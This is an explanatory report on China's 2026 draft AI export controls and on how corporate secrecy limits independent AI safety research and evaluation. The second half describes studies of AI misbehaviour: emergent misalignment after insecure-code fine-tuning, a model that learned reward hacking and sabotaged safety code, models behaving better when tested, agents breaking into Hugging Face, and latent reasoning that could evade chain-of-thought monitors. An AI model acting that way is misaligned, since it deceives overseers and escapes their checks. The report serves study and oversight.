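One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and to register any exports already under way. They decide for themselves whether the requirement applies. It covers selling a technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring ownership or control of it to a foreign company. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) reports that companies must state the recipient, destination, purpose and estimated value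 on the form. Those questions suit a sale to one customer better than a file that anyone can download, but the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

Registration shows the ministry what companies are exporting but does not license those exports. The proposed bans and licensing requirements have no legal force until a final catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which the ministry had required registration while its list was still a draft.

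The requirement on changes of ownership follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese authorities forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. Under the new catalogue, a similar sale could need an export licence even if the company had first moved its headquarters abroad.

### Three cases

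**A large mixture of experts.** Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2 trillion weights, of which it uses 50 billion for each token, on 30 trillion tokens. The usual formula counts only the active weights:

C ≈ 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 9% of the compute threshold, and the company would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach it. But the draft still covers the model because it has 2 trillion weights in total. An ordinary model of the same size, which uses every weight for every token, would take 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and exceed both thresholds.

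The size criterion therefore suits Chinese developers' models better than the compute criterion does, but it is easier to avoid. The company could remove a few experts from each layer to bring the total down to 1.9 trillion weights. If it kept 50 billion weights active, the training compute would stay the same and the model would probably perform about as well. Only the ranking criterion could then bring the model under the rule.

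Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, well above the size threshold. But Moonshot published the weights and a technical report in late July, so the proposed controls don't cover either. Foreign companies could keep running and modifying the model, and cloud providers could keep hosting it.

The exemption covers only the K3 material that Moonshot made public. Moonshot would still need a licence to give a foreign partner any restricted training technology that it has kept private. Any successor above one of the thresholds would have new weights, so it would need an automatic licence before release.

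Four days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps a model answer more requests with the same chips. It contains no model, but Colville argues that the draft may well cover it. Techniques for faster inference are on the list of core technology, and DeepInfer supports DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, then the most used model on OpenRouter. Its position there would satisfy the ranking criterion if the ministry accepts OpenRouter's figures. Colville thinks it might, because two of China's main state news organisations already cite them.

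The opposite reading is also reasonable, because DeepInfer is general infrastructure and a company might not regard it as part of any particular model. If it does count as core technology, a modest software improvement could need a licence because one popular model uses it, while the same improvement from a less successful company would not. Under either reading, other people can freely share the version that is already public.

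### Monitoring, protection or leverage

In its explanation, the ministry emphasises the risk that criminals or hostile groups could use AI to write malicious code and attack critical infrastructure. Reuters adds that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing. Fear of such attacks explains the ban on hacking systems, but not the treatment of leading models in general, because a licence that the government grants automatically does not stop a criminal from downloading a powerful model.

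Protecting intellectual property is a better explanation for some of the other entries. ChinaTalk puts the controls on leading models, chip designs and computing clusters mainly in this group. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China once relied on imported technology, now exports its own as well, and has to stop core technologies from leaving. In 2020, China's leader, Xi Jinping, described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security, so officials may not distinguish sharply between the two aims.

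The draft lets companies publish weights easily, even though usable weights reveal the architecture, so keeping designs secret does not seem to be the government's main aim. The draft gives much more protection to technology that companies already keep private, such as training code, and to start-ups that foreigners want to buy.

Colville thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor open releases, not obstruct them. Automatic licences fit this view, as does the decision to make companies register before the list was final. ChinaTalk similarly expects the registrations to help officials decide which technologies need a licence. Publishing models is also part of the government's strategy, partly because cheap Chinese AI wins customers in poorer countries.

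The system is built for monitoring, but Colville notes that the ministries could later use it to delay a model, stop its release or direct it to chosen recipients. After China introduced export controls on rare earths in April 2025, the commerce ministry processed licences so slowly that foreign manufacturers ran short of the minerals. Those were ordinary licences, though, and the ministry has not previously used automatic ones to disrupt trade.

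The threat would also be weaker with AI models. Factories that use rare earths need new deliveries, but a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it indefinitely. China could deny foreigners only the next model, which matters most if no other country offers a comparable open one. Blocking releases would also drive users to competitors and undo much of what Chinese companies gained by publishing. The draft is best read as a monitoring system for open models, although it would let the government restrict them later without a new law.

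### Registrations and releases after the draft

On 23 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations for open releases and for licensing models abroad. MiniMax had registered some recent models and some it had yet to release, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), by the Chinese news service 财联社. The founder of an AI start-up told 财联社 that smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess what the law allowed. He expected other open-weight developers to copy the two companies.

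Both companies finished registering within a week, which suggests that registration doesn't have to delay a release. But they are among China's best-known AI companies, and the state broadcaster was using them to reassure foreign customers. As Exame notes, the announcement didn't identify the models or countries involved, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek had registered DeepInfer. The announcement also doesn't show how long a licence would take.

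Anything companies published before the final catalogue took effect would count as public and be exempt from the new licences, so ChinaTalk expected some to rush out models above the thresholds. DeepInfer's timing fits this, but DeepSeek could have planned the release long before.

Colville warned that the new requirements might delay or prevent some deals with foreign cloud companies, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Such problems are most likely when a Chinese developer wants a foreign provider to host a model before its weights are public, because the provider can simply download them once they are.

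The government stopped taking comments on 15 November. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that several companies had already become more careful. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes how Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and how Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba introduced the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

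Companies had reasons besides the proposed ban to weaken their models' hacking abilities. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm with their cyber and biological abilities. Z.ai had already been cautious in releasing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft.

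Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret. Under the draft, it could sell online access to a closed Qwen model anywhere without a licence, but would need an automatic licence to publish the weights. That small difference seems unlikely to determine whether Alibaba publishes them, because the company also makes money by selling access. If Alibaba keeps its best models closed, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, the draft will have made that choice slightly easier.

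DeepSeek continued to publish, announcing on 1 December that it had open-sourced a DeepInfer framework tailored to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Global Times, which doesn't explain how this release relates to the one in October. Two days later Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal. Companies had to register their exports, but they did not yet know when the new licences would start or how the automatic ones would work.

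## 2025 to 2026: what secrecy means for independent research and safety work

Independent safety researchers can study only what developers make available to them. China's draft licences and the American proposals against Chinese models could both reduce the supply of strong open weights, and the leading American companies publish little about their methods. How much this hinders research depends on whether an experiment requires the weights or training data, or only a chat window.

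### What each kind of access permits

A researcher who can only send queries can still measure how a model behaves. In April 2025, outsiders noticed that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version, as Casper and colleagues recount. Queries can also show roughly how rare harmful answers are. If a model gives none in n independent attempts, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 attempts without a harmful answer suggest a rate under 1%.

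That limit applies only to the kind of question the researcher asked. It also doesn't hold if the model behaves better when it detects a test, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. The provider may also change the model or its filters during a study.

Some companies also let researchers fine-tune a closed model by uploading example conversations. Researchers can then see how training changes the model's behaviour, but they never see the altered weights, and the company can reject their examples.

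Someone who has a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text, and change them to see what happens. If removing one pattern of activations stops a behaviour, that pattern helped to cause it. To find out where the behaviour came from, a researcher also needs the training data and checkpoints, which make it possible to see when the behaviour appeared or to train a small model without the suspected texts.

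| Access | What a researcher can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the model behaves on the prompts tried | Why it behaves that way |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | How further training changes its behaviour | What changed inside the model |
| Weights | Which internal patterns cause a behaviour | Where the patterns came from |
| Weights, data, code and checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared and what probably taught it | Whether a larger model would do the same |

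### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which began with an accidental discovery. They had used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples, all showing an assistant writing insecure code without mentioning the flaws. When people asked the model ordinary questions, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways its developer did not intend. The figure was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

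Training on secure code instead did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example asked for it to teach a security class. So the insecure code alone did not cause the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

The researchers discovered the effect and narrowed down its cause through the interface, but they could not look inside GPT-4o to see what the training had changed. They repeated the experiment on open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights, which showed the effect more weakly.

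In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that training data such as bad medical advice made open models misaligned much more effectively than earlier datasets had. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of answers remained coherent. The effect appeared even in a Qwen model with only 500 million weights, small enough for a student to study on one ordinary graphics card.

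In a companion paper, the group looked for the cause in a larger Qwen model. They averaged its activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference:

v = mean(h_misaligned) − mean(h_aligned)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. They then removed the part of h that lies along v while the model was answering:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

where u is v scaled to length 1. This greatly reduced the misaligned answers. It even worked when they took v from one fine-tuned copy and applied it to a copy trained on different bad advice, so the two kinds of training had apparently changed the model in a similar way. The experiment needs the weights, since a commercial API does not let customers edit activations.

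OpenAI could do this kind of research on GPT-4o itself. Its paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also from June 2025, identified an internal feature associated with villainous characters and showed that turning it up or down changed how misaligned the model was. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. Anthropic reported a related effect in November 2025. A model that had learned to cheat in some of the company's real training environments for coding also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research.

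Researchers found a simple internal control for the misbehaviour in both Qwen and GPT-4o, so the small models were a good guide to the mechanism. They were of little use for predicting how often a frontier model would misbehave, because the insecure code affected GPT-4o much more than Qwen and hardly affected the smaller GPT-4o mini. A company's safety team can measure the rate on its own model, but outsiders have to take the team's explanation of the cause largely on trust.

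### How much research depends on open weights

Nobody seems to have counted how much safety research uses open-weight models, or how much uses Chinese ones. Someone could do so, since Coakley and colleagues searched conference papers for open code in a similar way.

The evidence so far consists of examples. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. The start-up Goodfire, for instance, trained tools that break R1's activations into recognisable features. R1 was particularly useful because researchers could also read its raw reasoning. Much of the follow-up work on emergent misalignment used Qwen, though the effect also appeared in Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

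If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, researchers could continue this work with the copies they have, but it would slowly become less relevant. An open model six months behind the frontier today would be a year and a half behind in a year if nobody published a better one. Researchers could switch to American open models for many experiments, but in mid-2026 the best of those were weaker than the best Chinese ones.

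### Architectures that reason without readable text

Weights also matter because they reveal the architecture, and a change in architecture could remove one of the main ways of overseeing a reasoning model. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper argues that people or other AI systems can read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and sometimes catch the model planning to cheat or deceive, but that this opportunity is fragile.

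The opportunity exists because of how a transformer works. Information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and attention can carry it to later tokens, but never back down to a lower layer. A model with 61 layers can therefore do at most 61 layers of hidden work in a row. To continue a longer calculation, it has to write a token and read it back in at the bottom layer, so on hard problems some of the reasoning has to pass through text.

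A different design could skip the text by feeding the top layer's activations straight back into the bottom layer. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) carries at most 17 bits of information. A list of 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. This could make reasoning more efficient, but a person can't read a list of activations.

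Researchers at Meta had tried such a design, called Coconut, in December 2024 on the small model GPT-2. It scored 97% on a test of logical planning, compared with 77.5% for ordinary written reasoning, but 34% on school mathematics, compared with 43%. Because Meta published the results, everyone could see that they were mixed. If a company had made the idea work on a frontier model and kept it secret, outsiders would not know that their main method of oversight had stopped working.

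They would also struggle to find out. The company could train the model to write a plausible explanation next to its hidden reasoning, and a user would see ordinary text. A researcher with the weights would notice the loop as soon as they ran the model, and could edit the written reasoning to check whether the answer changed, which it should if the model relies on the text. Customers who receive only a summary can't run this test. Long pauses between tokens might be a clue, but slow chips or a busy data centre can cause them too.

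*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when choosing an architecture. OpenAI did some of this in December 2025, when it published a set of tests and found that monitors that read the reasoning caught much more than monitors that saw only a model's actions and answers. In January 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tested how well one model could catch another doing a secret side task and how much seeing the other model's reasoning helped, as described in a progress report (METR 2026).

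In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. So those models still wrote out at least some of their reasoning. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access that October but withheld its models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Without the architecture, METR can test whether the chains of thought seem to match a model's behaviour, but it can't check for itself whether the model also does some reasoning that it doesn't write out.

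### What evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. The next month a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible.

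The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A contract that Reuters saw let a company block the publication of its confidential information. Such terms are normal in business, but here the confidential information may be evidence that a model is dangerous.

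Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it only wanted to remove confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

Anthropic announced three levels of access for evaluators on 15 October. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. At the middle level they see more and can publish without permission, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly dispute. The highest level gives them similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee. Only METR had this level at first, and six of its staff received company computers and desks. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological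 risks, started at the lowest level, so Anthropic could block publication of its findings in an area where Amodei considers the danger especially serious.

A company can influence a report without vetoing it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, and received more complete records only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, though the investigators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They admitted that some of their decisions reflected a worry that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

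More than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Evaluators are most vulnerable to retaliation, because the company they criticise decides whether to give them access again.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR used its access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, studying internal data and interviewing staff from 12 August to 29 October. It published the results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but warned that this figure was very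 uncertain.

Outsiders could not have reached this estimate, because it depends on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a person with only the public models could reasonably argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump.

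Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

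METR was allowed to say what kind of evidence was missing, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research down, such as a shortage of chips or data. METR said it saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the assessment and it had little confidence in the conclusion. The public therefore got a low-confidence opinion, without the evidence behind it, on the question that matters most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement more than they ideally should.

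In informal surveys, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If METR had published only the survey results and redacted its reasoning, readers would have greatly overestimated the speed-up.

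Confidential access still revealed things the public would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

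In its May review, METR (2026) had also found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Reviewers with confidential access can evidently still criticise a company in public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access to models and free tokens, some of which it uses for its own research and engineering.

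### Why AI-driven research could make secret methods more valuable

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, the extra progress came from better methods, data and engineering, which a company can keep secret.

If better methods cut the compute a model needs threefold a year, a six-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many chips. If AI doubles the rate of progress, the reduction becomes ninefold a year and the same lead is equivalent to having 3 times as many chips. These numbers are only illustrative, because METR measured benchmark scores, not training efficiency.

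A secret gains this extra value only if the lead still lasts six months. If rivals' AI systems also double the speed of their research, they might rediscover the method in three months, which brings the advantage back to 9^0.25, or about 1.7. The value of secrecy therefore rises most when the leader speeds up more than everyone else. A leader can do this by keeping its best research model for its own staff.

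Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer in interviews in 2025, half thought that companies would keep models able to do AI research for internal use, and a fifth thought that companies would release them. Researchers mentioned competitive advantage as a reason to keep such models internal in 12 of the 25 interviews, and limited compute in 10. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case a company would earn more by using the model than by selling it. The main argument for release, raised in 10 interviews, was that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors.

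If companies do keep these models, outside researchers will be studying systems that are less and less like the ones doing the research.

### The case for keeping some findings private

McCandlish's worry about a roadmap is reasonable if rapid progress is dangerous, because explaining how to go faster makes the danger worse. But the same redaction also protects Anthropic's business, and METR published two weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much safety and commercial interest each contributed to the redaction, though METR's staff are better placed to judge because they saw the evidence.

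Safety findings can also help improve capabilities. In 2022 Anthropic researchers who wanted to understand transformers described induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier example of a pattern and copy what came next. Later that year Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford used tests based on this behaviour to design H3, an architecture meant to process long texts faster. The papers on emergent misalignment could be misused more directly, because they explain how to make a model hostile. But they also warned developers that harmless-looking fine-tuning could have this effect, and anyone who wants a harmful open model can already train for that directly.

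Evaluators can leak secrets too. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed the organisation's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A non-profit may be an easier target than the company whose secrets it holds, and every additional evaluator adds another target.

Some of the most useful safety research needs the strongest models, which only their developers have. Anthropic could study misbehaviour that arose in its real training environments, while outsiders had to induce similar misbehaviour with artificial data. This is a good argument for safety teams inside companies, but those teams may not publish what they find or look for problems their employer would rather not know about.

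### What each remedy would let outsiders verify

| Remedy | What outsiders could check | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Structured access | A closed model's behaviour and, with deep enough access, its causes | How the company trained the model, and whether customers get the same one |
| Legal protection for good-faith testing | Failures that ordinary users can trigger | Everything that queries can't show |
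| Delayed publication | Whether a method works as described | Anything about current models |
| Public computing | Published methods, and claims about open models | Claims about closed models |
| Auditors with confidential access | The auditor's record and reasoning | The secret evidence itself |

Structured access would have been enough for Betley's discovery, since OpenAI's interface let customers fine-tune GPT-4o. A better research interface could also run approved experiments on activations and return the results without handing over the weights. Computing is not the main obstacle, since removing a direction such as v takes very little of it. The company would have to accept experiments that might embarrass it. A programme that funds only well-defined proposals would also probably have missed this effect, which researchers found by accident.

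Legal protection matters because most companies' terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tests those safeguards can lose an account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who do such testing in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies could make this promise with little burden and without revealing secrets. It is also the only remedy in the table that lets outsiders test a closed model without first asking its developer, though an account still only lets them query or fine-tune the model.

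Delayed publication eventually gives outsiders the most complete information about a method, but a delay of any given length leaves them further behind as research speeds up. If METR is right, a six-month embargo at Anthropic now covers about as much progress as a one-year embargo did before October 2025. A company could publish a hash of the withheld document when the embargo begins. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Readers could later use the hash to confirm that the company had not rewritten its findings to look better.

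Public computing would help universities most with research on open models. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging whether research is trustworthy and reproducible. That is a sensible division of labour, but while enough chips would let a university train a model from a published design, chips alone wouldn't let it reproduce a result from a closed model such as Claude, whose design is not public.

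Confidential auditors can examine evidence that other outsiders can't see. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on sabotage risk and an internal team's critical draft review, and let METR question key employees. The public can check such an auditor only indirectly, by looking at its funding, its past disagreements with companies and what it says about redactions. It would help if a second auditor, chosen by somebody other than the company, could see the same evidence.

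An auditor could also settle the question about hidden reasoning without the company publishing its architecture. The company would show the auditor the design in confidence, and the auditor would report whether the model can carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A yes or no would give competitors little help in building the model. Anthropic's October agreement doesn't allow this check, because it excludes model architecture from what METR can see.
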